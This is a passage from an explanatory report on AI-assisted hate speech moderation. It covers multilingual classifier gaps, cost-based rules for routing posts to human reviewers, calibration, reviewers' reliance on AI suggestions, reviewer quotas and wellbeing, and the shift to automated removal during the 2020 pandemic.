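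LLMs might narrow these gaps because they can handle dozens of languages without separate training for each. Sabadin and colleagues tested this in eleven languages, using short posts that native speakers had written or checked. They measured how well each system ranked implied hate above harmless posts that look hateful, such as counter-speech. The models' figures are AUCs, and the native speakers' figures are the average of their accuracy on hateful posts and their accuracy on harmless ones.

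| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger models were much better in nine of the eleven languages but barely better than chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. So the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew, from 0.20 with the small Qwen3Guard to 0.29 with the large one. In Arabic, the large model missed 63% of implied hate, compared with 50% for the small one. Native speakers did well on the same posts, so the posts weren't impossible to judge.

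A model may misjudge speech even in a language it officially supports. PolyGuard, for example, was trained on 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi. But much of the multilingual training data for such models is machine-translated English, which may teach a model little about how people in Cairo or Delhi insult each other. Hindi speakers also often type in Latin letters, and a model trained mostly on Hindi in Devanagari script may not recognise the words.

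The test has limits. Developers built these models to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate social media, and all three are small by current standards. Two of the paper's authors work for a company that makes safety software. A leading commercial model might do much better in Arabic, but a platform would have to pay to run it on every post or find another way to choose the posts that need it.

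Work by local speakers is slower, but it supplies knowledge of language and culture that the models lack. AfriHate, a set of hate speech datasets in 15 African languages, relied on native speakers who knew the regional culture. AfriHate describes some places where platforms barely moderate and others where keyword filters remove posts without regard to context. BSR found the same two failures in Hebrew and Arabic.

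Checking only for wrongful removals makes such a failure easy to miss. The large Qwen3Guard missed 77% of the implied hate in romanised Hindi, compared with 9% in English. But it flagged 20% of the harmless posts in romanised Hindi, the lowest rate of any language and below the 26% in English, so an auditor with only that figure would conclude that it treats Hindi speakers best.

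## Which posts should go to a human reviewer?

Reviewers can't read every post, and they can correct the software's mistakes only on the posts they see. If the system sends them the wrong posts, its worst mistakes go uncorrected.

### From score to queue

Before anyone reads a new post, the system may compare it with a bank of images and videos that reviewers have already judged, and apply their earlier decision to any match. If nothing matches, a classifier scores the post, and the system uses thresholds to decide whether to remove it, leave it up or send it to the review queue. The bus post, with its score of 0.71, goes to the queue.

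Meta ranks the queue by severity and spread as well as score, so a likely death threat that is spreading fast should come before the bus post, which has forty views. If reviewers disagree or don't know enough to decide, the post can go to specialists.

In May 2023, during a political crisis in Pakistan, a politician called in parliament for the "sacrifice" and "hanging" of public officials, himself included. A news outlet's video of the speech was shared about 20,000 times on Facebook, and Meta's automated systems flagged it 45 times as possible incitement to violence. One reviewer found a violation and another found none. Policy and subject experts then decided that the video broke no rule. Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, a group of independent experts that reviews some of its decisions, and the Board agreed. The 45 flags were weak evidence of a violation, since the systems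 were probably reacting to the same few words each time. But the flags did lead to human review, which a post with only forty views might never receive.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple cost rule can set the two thresholds. Let *p* be the probability that a post is hateful, *a* the cost of wrongly removing it, *b* the cost of wrongly leaving it up and *r* the cost of a review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are then:

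- automatic removal: *a*(1 − *p*)
- leaving the post up: *bp*
- review: *r*

Review is cheaper than leaving the post up if *p* is above *r*/*b*, and cheaper than removing it if *p* is below 1 − *r*/*a*. So a reviewer is worth using when

*r*/*b* < *p* < 1 − *r*/*a*

Suppose a wrong removal counts as a loss of 10, a hateful post left up as a loss of 20 and a review as a loss of 1. The review band then runs from 0.05 to 0.90, and the bus post goes to a reviewer. If a review counts as a loss of 5, the band shrinks to between 0.25 and 0.50, and the system removes the bus post without review. If a review counts as a loss of more than about 6.7, the band disappears and no post goes to a reviewer.

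The review cost can include the harm to the reviewer and the delay, as well as wages. The other two costs are value judgements.

Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the band further. If a reviewer misjudges a share *e* of hateful and allowed posts alike, the expected cost of a review rises to *r* + *e*(*bp* + *a*(1 − *p*)). With the same costs for wrong decisions, the bands become:

| Reviewer's error rate | Band if a review costs 1 | Band if a review costs 5 |
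|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.05 to 0.90 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.11 to 0.73 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.17 to 0.58 | None |

If the reviewer is wrong one time in five, the bus post falls outside the band even when each review adds little loss. Removing the post automatically has an expected loss of 2.9, while sending it to review has an expected loss of 4.4, mostly because the reviewer might restore a hateful post. The table probably overstates reviewers' accuracy, because they are likely to make more mistakes on ambiguous posts, and the band is full of those.

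If there are too few reviewers for the whole band, they should start with the posts where a review saves the most. An accurate reviewer saves the smaller of *bp* and *a*(1 − *p*), minus the cost of the review. If a review costs 1, the saving for the bus post is 1.9. A possible death threat might score only 0.08 but cost 100 if it were real and stayed up. Reviewing it saves 7, so it should come before the bus post. Under a fixed review threshold of 0.60, it would stay up without being reviewed.

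### When a score of 0.9 doesn't mean 90%

The rule works only if scores are calibrated, meaning that about 71% of the posts that score 0.71 really are hateful. Many models are poorly calibrated. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a cheap commercial model on comments from the Civil Comments dataset. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of human raters on average had called it toxic. If reviews cost 1, a platform that trusted the score would remove these comments automatically, although the raters' figure puts them in the review band.

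Calibration, like precision, gets worse when hateful posts are rarer on the platform than in the test set. If half the test posts are hateful and those scored 0.9 have a 90% chance of being hateful, posts with the same score would have only about an 8% chance on a platform where 1% of posts are hateful, assuming the posts are otherwise similar.

The standard fix, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw score by a fixed number before converting it to a probability. Dividing by 3 turns a probability of 0.97 into 0.76, which moves a post from automatic removal into the review band. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose LLMs, most of them small, on seven sets of harmful and harmless content. All six were overconfident, and temperature scaling reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

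But temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the posts. If a platform sends the 1,000 least certain posts to reviewers each day, it will send the same 1,000 after scaling. Reviewers will catch more errors if the model is less certain when it is wrong. In Hu's test, when the least certain half of the items went to a person, Gemma 2 9B's error rate on the other half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all items. OLMo 2 7B still got 24.7% of the other half wrong, even though its calibration error was among the lowest.

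Calibration is also hard to measure when annotators disagree. The usual method compares a model's confidence with its accuracy against the majority label, and *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports an argument that this is unsound for disputed posts. If six in ten annotators call each of 100 posts hateful, a model that scores every post 0.6 matches their split exactly. But the majority label is "hateful" for all 100 posts, so by the usual method the model is badly underconfident.

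### Routing by doubt, by skill or by rule

A common practice is to send reviewers the highest-scoring posts. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed sending the least certain ones instead. They ranked comments by *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.5, and let the model decide the rest. The accuracy of the whole system is then

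model's accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed posts that the model got wrong

For example, if a model is right on 92% of posts, and reviewers see 10% of posts and correct the model on about 40% of those, the system's accuracy is 96%. Kivlichan and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia comments and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and about a million comments from news sites. Sending reviewers the comments the model was least certain about gave better overall results than sending those with the highest scores, whichever model they used and whether reviewers saw 0.1% or 20% of comments. On the Wikipedia comments, changing which comments went to reviewers helped more than any change to the model.

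The reviewers in that study were simulated and never made mistakes. The result also depends on the software being allowed to remove posts by itself. If only a reviewer can remove a post, as in the Twitter staffing simulation, it makes sense to start with the highest scores, because any hateful post that reviewers don't reach stays up. Reviews also aren't necessarily most useful at 0.5, where doubt is greatest. With the costs of 10 and 20 used above, a review reduces the expected cost most at a probability of one in three.

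Unlike uncertainty routing, learning to defer takes into account the reviewer's weaknesses as well as the model's. The system trains on posts that have both a trusted label and a reviewer's decision, and learns to hand over posts that the reviewer is more likely than the model to get right. For example, if the model judges 60% of posts in an Arabic dialect correctly, the system should defer to a local reviewer who judges 86% correctly, but not if the only reviewer on shift doesn't know the dialect and judges 55% correctly. It is hard to get enough of this training data and to keep it up to date as staff and policies change.

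With conditional delegation, people decide in advance where to trust the model. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested a version in which people choose keywords, and the system acts on a comment only if it contains one of them and the model also classifies it as toxic. The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers to write either these rules or ordinary keyword rules without a model, for comments from Wikipedia or Reddit.

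The model had learned from Wikipedia comments, and on Wikipedia, combining it with keyword rules was more precise than using either alone. On Reddit, the combination beat the model alone but not the rules alone. Showing people the words that the model relied on most made their Reddit rules less precise, apparently because it led them to pick common swear words. So delegation can limit the damage from a poor model without making it worth using. Lai and colleagues had already deployed a version of their model in an unfamiliar community, a Reddit forum, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because of false alarms.

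For hate speech, delegation seems most useful against mistakes that people already know about. A platform could let its classifier automatically remove posts that compare people to insects, but send any that contain quotation marks to a reviewer. A reviewer would then see the bus post even if it scored 0.99, whereas uncertainty routing would let the classifier remove it.

### Is an LLM's stated confidence a good guide?

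An LLM can state its confidence in a verdict, but how useful that figure is depends on the model. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, asked four LLMs to classify the posts in HateCheck. For DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, a randomly chosen correct verdict had a better than 90% chance of having higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash the chance was 78%, and 84% of its mistakes had a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Reviewers would not see those mistakes if a platform sent them only verdicts with confidence below 0.9.

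The fourth model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups, often because it treated the statements about women as personal dislike. A confidence threshold would not close this gap, because the models' confidence in their mistakes did not vary systematically with the group.

The probability a model assigns internally to its answer may be a better signal than the confidence it states. Hu found that this probability was better at separating mistakes from correct verdicts for all six LLMs, although stated confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy.

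Using an LLM to label training data can also make a classifier's confidence a weaker signal of which posts need review. In the study of German TikTok comments, Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on human labels made between 2% and 14% of their mistakes with confidence above 0.90. For classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels, the share was between 11% and 30%. The cheaper GPT-5.2 labels produced better classifiers, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes would bypass review.

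In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let an LLM answer yes, no, that the evidence is inconclusive, or that the policy is inconclusive. A second, much simpler model combines this answer with the LLM's stated confidence and internal probabilities to predict whether the LLM is right. Cases with too little evidence go to senior reviewers, and gaps in the policy go back to the people who maintain it. For the bus post, inconclusive evidence would mean that someone should read the thread, while an inconclusive policy would mean that policy staff should decide what to do about insults quoted without comment. The team left out step-by-step reasoning because it made the LLMs more confident without improving calibration.

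In a test on about 900 text decisions by GPT-4o-mini, this method sent 148 to reviewers, compared with 331 for the best simpler method. Bachar and colleagues report that the cost fell from $132 to $38, but their formula overstates the saving by counting the benefit of catching a mistake twice. It adds a cost for every mistake that gets through and also subtracts an amount for every mistake caught. Without that subtraction, their figures imply a cost of about $120, compared with about $220 for the simpler method and $127 for never using a reviewer.

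The routing was much better, but the benefit of review barely exceeded its cost. The team assumed that a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, so a review is worthwhile only if the LLM is more than 64% likely to be wrong. A platform that assigns a higher cost to mistakes would benefit more from the same method.

### Costly mistakes and disputed posts

Besides catching mistakes, a platform may want people to decide the posts that divide opinion, and those can be different posts. In Yadav's main example, leaving up a toxic comment costs 5, a wrong removal costs 1 and a review costs 0.5. If raters split evenly on a comment, removing it has an expected cost of 0.5, so a review saves nothing, and under the cost rule the most disputed comments are hardly worth reviewing.

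The commercial model's own confidence was no better than chance at finding the comments that divided raters most. Yadav got better results by asking it six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, and counting the uncertain answers. This count had an AUC of 0.75 for disputed comments, but only 0.52 on a separate hate speech dataset. It was also no better than random selection at reducing costs. The model's ordinary confidence did reduce costs well, but partly by luck, because miscalibration happened to put its most uncertain scores near the threshold that minimised costs.

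Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for disputed posts by comparing one LLM's verdicts and reasons under five prompts, which told it to focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. On 1,000 posts, this method had an AUC of 0.72 for identifying those that people disagreed about most, compared with 0.61 for a single stated confidence. People disagreed most when the five prompts produced similar reasons but different verdicts.

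That pattern covered 127 posts, a manageable number for reviewers. But fewer than four of the five prompts agreed on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so sending every post with disagreement to a reviewer would save little work. The method also needs five LLM calls per post, and nobody has tested it with professional moderators.

A reviewer's verdict on a disputed post may only add one more opinion, as the first two reviews of the Pakistani video did. Sending a few posts of each disputed kind to policy staff would probably be more useful, because their ruling can then apply to the rest.

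### When the wrong posts skip review

The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes several posts that Meta's systems misjudged with high confidence. During the Israel–Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its removal thresholds for posts from the region under several policies, including hate speech. This caught more violations but also removed many posts that broke no rule. The Board's Al-Shifa Hospital case concerned a post with footage of a strike in Gaza. Meta's system removed the post based on a classifier score and rejected the user's appeal in the same way, with no human review at either stage.

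Lower thresholds can make sense in a crisis if hateful posts become more dangerous. But wrongly removing evidence of a war also does more harm than wrongly removing an ordinary post, so under the cost rule more high-scoring posts should go to a human reviewer. Meta instead let the software remove more posts without human review.

Posts that match an image in a matching bank can also be removed without human review. A reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of these banks, and the system removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% succeeded, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. Sending the bank entry itself back to a human reviewer after, say, ten successful appeals would have prevented most of these removals.

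The opposite failure involved a Facebook post in Polish that urged transgender people to kill themselves. It showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves and a reference to spring cleaning. The user described themselves as transphobic in their bio. Meta's automated systems missed these clues, and the company left the post up until the Board intervened. The Board blamed enforcement rather than the policy, and said the systems that prioritise posts for review also need training on coded language.

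A wider review band might not have helped, because a classifier that doesn't recognise the code can give such a post a score near zero. User reports can also send posts to reviewers, but Meta's technology settles some reports without one. A platform could require a Polish-speaking reviewer for any report that alleges encouragement of suicide, whatever the post's score. To find coded posts that nobody reports, it would have to check random samples of what the system left up.

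## What does a reviewer need in order to correct the machine?

A post can be removed by mistake even after it reaches a reviewer. In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture on Facebook of a wampum belt, a traditional art form that records stories in woven shells. The belt was about the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. Its title, "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", quoted a phrase that summed up the policy behind such schools. The artist described each image on the belt and wrote that the "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

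According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision, one classifier flagged the post as possible hate speech with low confidence. Another predicted that many people would see it, so Meta's system sensibly sent it to a person. A reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region removed it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer in the same region also judged it to be hate speech. Meta restored the post only after the Board selected the case.

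Meta told the Board that a reviewer needed no knowledge of the schools to apply the exception for condemning hate speech, because the artist had stated the purpose. But it couldn't explain why two reviewers got it wrong, since reviewers don't record their reasons. The Board suspected that they had too little time or training, and perhaps little familiarity with the oppression of Indigenous peoples in North America. Meta also instructed reviewers, in its internal guidance, to lean towards removal when intent was unclear, and gave them little help in recognising counter-speech.

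Nothing in this account suggests that the reviewers were deferring to the classifier, whose result was uncertain. They may have reacted to the same three words. Fixing the review screen would not have been enough if the problem was a lack of time, guidance or knowledge, but researchers have tested the screen most.

### The pull of a suggested verdict

For *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,400 crowdworkers in the United States to rate 100 tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). GPT-3, an early large language model, had written two arguments about each tweet, one that it was hateful and one that it wasn't, so one was always wrong.

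| What people read with the tweet | Average rating, non-hateful tweets | Average rating, hateful tweets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| An argument that it was hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| An argument that it wasn't | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both arguments | 3.14 | 3.97 |

A wrong argument moved the average rating by about 0.4 to 0.5 points. Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. That figure is probably too high. Each verdict came from just three people, and different people rated the tweets with and without explanations, so some verdicts would have changed anyway.

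Showing people an argument for each side barely changed the averages, though people still misclassified many individual tweets. Longer, step-by-step arguments for both sides led to fewer mistakes, but they averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them didn't scroll to the end.

Showing annotators a model's suggestions can also distort the tests that platforms use to measure the model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination. Without help, the majority vote of five annotators matched only 40% of GPT-4's labels. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, it matched between 81% and 87%. These annotators worked no faster but felt more confident.

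Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Like many hate speech decisions, the task allowed more than one plausible answer, though it didn't involve abuse. A platform that measures its model's accuracy by showing reviewers the model's verdicts and asking them to check them will probably overestimate it.

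Experience seems to help a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowdworkers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI supplied a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the crowdworkers 76%. People who saw no AI suggestion did better on the same questions.

### One suggestion or several

The form of the advice can matter a great deal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a mock social media feed and choose the German law each post broke. The participants were ordinary users, not reviewers. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested law with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws. In the groups with help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about another.

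| Type of help | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Median time when AI was right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments about several laws | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

The arguments prevented many mistakes when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, their effect was not statistically significant. Plausible errors, such as naming the law on incitement instead of the one on hate speech, did the most damage. Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote in their reports.

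Which design gives better results overall depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is *q*, and the figures above hold, the two designs are equally accurate when

0.867*q* + 0.460(1 − *q*) = 0.820*q* + 0.740(1 − *q*)

This gives *q* ≈ 0.86. With a more accurate AI, the single suggestion produces fewer mistakes in total, but people using it still miss over half of the AI's errors. At the break-even point, people are right about 81% of the time with either design, while the AI alone would be right 86% of the time, so adding these participants would have made the decisions worse. Trained reviewers should do better, but a platform has to check this for its own reviewers.

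### Do explanations make reviewers more accurate or only faster?

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on 25 experienced professional moderators at Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the text of the rule, and a third with the important words tagged. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

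The moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post without an explanation. Showing them the rule made no measurable difference to their speed, and most said they looked at it only when in doubt. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. Accuracy didn't change with either type of explanation, even on posts where the explanation was wrong.

This is the best evidence here that professionals can resist bad explanations, but the test conditions favored the AI. Calabrese and colleagues used explanations prepared by people because the best available model was too poor at producing them. About 80% of the posts were hateful and had a correct explanation, whereas the posts in many real queues are mostly harmless. The study also treated crowdworkers' labels as the correct answers, although the moderators may have been better judges.

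Less experienced people became more accurate but slower. For *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 people through Clickworker, a crowdwork platform. The paper calls them moderators but doesn't establish that they were professionals. They judged posts from a dataset of implied hate. In some, a model had highlighted the group mentioned or the speaker's intent, such as a threat or an insulting comparison.

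| Type of help | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 67% | 27.0 |
| Intent highlighted | 79% | 33.3 |
| Random highlights instead of intent | 66% | 38.3 |
| Group highlighted | 68% | 34.1 |
| Model's confidence | 71% | 31.8 |
| Random confidence figure | 67% | 33.7 |

Highlighting the intent raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, to well above the classifier's 70%. Highlighting the group barely helped, perhaps because whom a post mentions is usually easy to see, while what the speaker is doing is harder to tell. Participants apparently couldn't distinguish real confidence figures from random ones, which suggests that showing reviewers a score alone may not help them. Five senior moderators chose the posts and kept only those on which at least four of them agreed, so the gain may not carry over to disputed posts.

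The two studies are compatible if professionals already know to look for an attack and a target. Tags would then save them some searching and show newcomers what to look for.

Advice may work best when it points out something the reviewer has overlooked. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 online participants whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. Participants always saw the verdict of one demographic group of annotators. They were right 49.8% of the time with that verdict alone, and 48.2% of the time when they also saw a strong model's prediction. Accuracy rose to 60.9% when an LLM instead listed cues that this group tended to miss.

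The correct answer was whatever most annotators had chosen, and the LLM had learned which cues to list from majority labels like these. Participants therefore improved partly because they learned what most annotators considered toxic. A platform could instead train a similar tool on its policy experts' decisions. In the wampum belt case, such a tool might have pointed to the quotation marks around the title, which the Oversight Board thought should have made a reviewer look more closely.

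The way AI advice is presented can also change how often people follow it without making them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this when comparing four ways of presenting the advice.

Asking users whether they like a design doesn't show whether it helps them catch errors. Meske and Bunde developed a screen for hate speech review that explains the AI's verdict, shows relevant context and lets moderators apply their own social and cultural knowledge. Wright's (2022) summary of their work, *Design Principles for User Interfaces in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, reports that nearly 200 people evaluated one version for usefulness and ease of use, and that most practitioners found the final design useful. But Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also found GPT-4's suggestions helpful while their labels were moving closer to GPT-4's.

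### Judging first and judging twice

A platform can hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has decided. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order in two experiments with mock criminal cases. In the first, 150 laypeople from Spain read witness statements about three defendants. Half saw an AI's assessment before judging, and half judged first. The AI was wrong about the last defendant. Across both experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging.

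Hiding a score has little downside when the reviewer will read the post anyway. Reviewers still get a hint, though, because they know the posts in their queue were flagged. Mixing in random unflagged posts would weaken that hint, but reviewers would have to read more harmless posts.

A second review helps most if the second reviewer makes different mistakes. Suppose reviewers misjudge 5% of ordinary posts and 60% of posts that require unfamiliar knowledge, and one post in 20 is of the latter kind (invented figures). A single reviewer then gets 7.75% of posts wrong. If mistakes were fully independent, two reviewers would both be wrong on 0.6% of posts. But the unfamiliar posts are hard for both of them, so the real figure is

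0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.60² ≈ 2.0%

Nearly nine in ten of these shared mistakes are on the unfamiliar posts. Sending an appeal to a reviewer who knows the relevant region would correct more of them than sending it to another reviewer with the same background as the first. Meta couldn't tell the Oversight Board whether reviewers were less accurate on posts from outside their region.

The second reviewer in the wampum case didn't know about the first decision or the appeal. Meta believed that this information would bias the review. That concern is fair because a suggested verdict can strongly influence people, but a reviewer who knows that the author objects may also read more carefully. The Board asked Meta to test the effect of telling reviewers.

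In its response to the case, Meta (2023) described a 2018 experiment in which reviewers knew they were doing a second review and could read a comment from the user. Only 2% of the information that users provided supported overturning the decision. Many comments just expressed anger or disagreement with the rules. A 2020 experiment added a menu with choices such as "Facebook misunderstood the context or intent of my post", and the results suggested that context could change some outcomes.

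The 2% figure is a weak argument against asking. If most of the original removals were correct, most comments couldn't have justified a reversal, and the few that could may be very valuable. The 2018 experiment also changed two things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of telling reviewers about the earlier decision.

Meta also explained that it doesn't usually ask reviewers why they allow a post, because the extra time would reduce the number of posts they can review. As a result, it had no ready sample of permitted counter-speech on which to test its reviewers or its software. One compromise would be to ask for a reason on a random one in 50 posts. If each reason took five seconds, this would add an average of only a tenth of a second per post.

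### Why agreeing can be the rational choice

Reviewers may accept a verdict they could have improved on because checking it isn't worth their while. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a simple rule. Let *P*_AI be the chance that the AI is right and *P*_H the chance that the person would be right after working it out. A correct decision earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. A person who wants the highest expected payoff accepts the AI's verdict if

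*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a reviewer who judges a post independently would be right 85% of the time, gains 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 for a wrong one, and spends effort worth 0.2 points on each post they judge. The reviewer does best by accepting any AI verdict with at least a 75% chance of being right. If the AI is right 78% of the time, the reviewer accepts everything, and the platform gets 70 more mistakes per 1,000 posts than if the reviewer had judged each one. Better training alone may not solve this, since the reviewer already knows how accurate they and the AI are.

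Anything that makes disagreeing more work increases λ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations and corrected fewer mistakes when correcting took extra effort. Requiring a written justification only for reversals would probably have the same effect.

Paying people for independent work can reduce their overreliance on AI, but the effect depends on which answers earn the bonus. Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus another 3p if they had worked out the answer themselves. The third earned 3p, plus 6p if they had worked out the answer themselves and the AI's confidence was too low for it to be expected to beat a person. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved the combined results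 of people and AI. The flat bonus given to the second group encouraged people to pursue the extra money at the expense of accuracy.

These bonuses rewarded correct independent judgement, even when it matched the AI's. A bonus for every disagreement would pay reviewers for overturning the AI's correct verdicts. A platform has to know the right answer before it can pay, so in practice it could reward only performance on posts that experts had checked, including posts with planted errors.

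### Seconds, scores and local knowledge

Quotas affect the same calculation, because every extra second on a doubtful post puts the reviewer behind. The Snapchat moderators averaged about 18 seconds a post, or roughly 200 posts an hour, twice the pace Tonneau and colleagues assumed for Twitter. Individual averages ranged from under 7 seconds to 45. Someone who reads four words a second gets through 72 words in 18 seconds, which may not be enough for the wampum post, with its title, list of images, explanation of the art form and apology to survivors.

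Automation can make an unchanged quota harder to meet. Suppose a reviewer's queue has 90 easy posts that take 10 seconds each and 10 hard ones that take 90 seconds each. The average is 18 seconds. If software then handles 60 of the easy posts, the average for the remaining 40 rises to 30 seconds. A company that keeps its target at 18 seconds per post gives reviewers only 60% of the time they need. Reviewers will probably make up most of the shortfall by rushing the hard posts, because they can't review the easy ones much faster.

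Accuracy scores can do similar damage. If a score measures agreement with colleagues, a third reviewer who left the wampum post up would have lost points for the only correct decision. Comparing reviewers' decisions with experts' is better, and Meta told the Oversight Board that it used expert decisions to measure wrongful removals. But Meta didn't measure accuracy separately for posts that condemn hate speech, so a reviewer who removed all of them could still have scored well overall. The Oversight Board has since urged Meta to publish its internal audits of how accurately people and software enforce the policy.

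Companies often give review work to people with little power to change how it is done. Stenzel and colleagues write that platforms outsource much of it to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where reviewers handle very distressing material in insecure jobs. The rules and software come largely from the Global North. A reviewer who could lose the job for missing a target has a strong reason not to question the machine's verdict, and an outsourced worker may have no easy way to tell the policy team that a rule is failing.

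Outsourcing can bring in local knowledge if companies give reviewers posts from regions they know. A reviewer in Nairobi may recognise an ethnic insult that staff in California would miss. That advantage disappears if the company sends reviewers posts from whichever region has a backlog.

### Does automation spare reviewers the worst?

The best argument for automation is that reading hate all day can injure people. Once a person has judged a violent video, a matching system can remove later copies without anyone watching them. LLMs that label training data similarly spare crowdworkers from reading it. If the software is about as accurate as a hurried reviewer, it is hard to justify exposing the reviewer just so the company can say a person was involved. Even a slightly less accurate system might be worth using if it prevented serious psychological harm.

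How much of reviewers' work automation removes depends on the platform. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites X's 2024 transparency report, which shows that automation handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech, so it spared X's reviewers almost none of this material. Newer models could handle much more, but software tends to handle the clear cases first. Stenzel and colleagues cite research showing that the cases left to people are often the most complex and distressing.

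The earlier example of a million posts shows how total exposure can fall while each reviewer's exposure rises. There, having GPT-6 Sol reread the flagged posts cut the queue from 32,000 to about 7,100. Suppose each reviewer reads 1,000 posts a day:

| | Without the LLM | With the LLM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewers needed | 32 | 7 |
| Hateful posts read in total | 1,450 | 1,131 |
| Hateful posts per reviewer | 45 | about 160 |

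Total exposure falls by 22%, but each remaining reviewer sees about three and a half times as many hateful posts. To keep each reviewer's count at 45, the company would need 25 reviewers who each read about 280 posts a day. It could then give them more time per post, shorter shifts or other work in between, but it would save far less money. Counting posts is a crude measure of harm, since one threat may be worse than 20 slurs. But it shows that the benefit to reviewers depends on staffing as well as software.

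The 319 hateful posts that drop out of the queue stay online because the LLM has wrongly cleared them, and the people they attack may read them. Software that misses a hateful post spares only the reviewer from reading it, whereas correctly removing the post spares users too.

Platforms can also change what reviewers see. *HateBuffer* proposes modifying hateful text to protect moderators' mental well-being. But the offensive details often decide the case. Under Meta's rule, it matters that the bus post compares migrants to insects, and a version that read only "an insult about migrants" would hide this. Reviewers would need a way to reveal the original, and they would probably use it most on close cases. The changes would then protect reviewers most on easy posts, which software is also most likely to take over.

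## What has happened where platforms replaced reviewers with AI?

Large platforms have twice shifted much of their reviewers' work to software, suddenly in 2020 and more deliberately since 2025. They made other changes both times, so a rise or fall in removals doesn't by itself show how well the software performed.

### The 2020 pandemic

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent most of their reviewers home because of the pandemic. Reviewers couldn't do all of the work from home, partly for privacy reasons, so both companies let software remove more posts without a person checking first.

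YouTube reported removing about 6.1 million videos from January to March, 11.4 million from April to June and 7.9 million from July to September. Users appealed fewer than 3% of the removals made from April to June. YouTube reversed half of the decisions they appealed, up from one in four from January to March. In September it told the Financial Times that it was giving some of the work back to human reviewers.

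The 50% reversal rate isn't the software's error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. YouTube reversed at most 1.5% of all removals (half of 3%), but the true share of mistakes could have been far higher, since most users never appealed. The doubling of the reversal rate is better evidence that removals became less accurate. This was partly YouTube's choice, because in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety it decided to accept more wrong removals rather than let harmful videos through. With a higher threshold for removal, the same software would have made fewer of these mistakes but missed more harmful videos.

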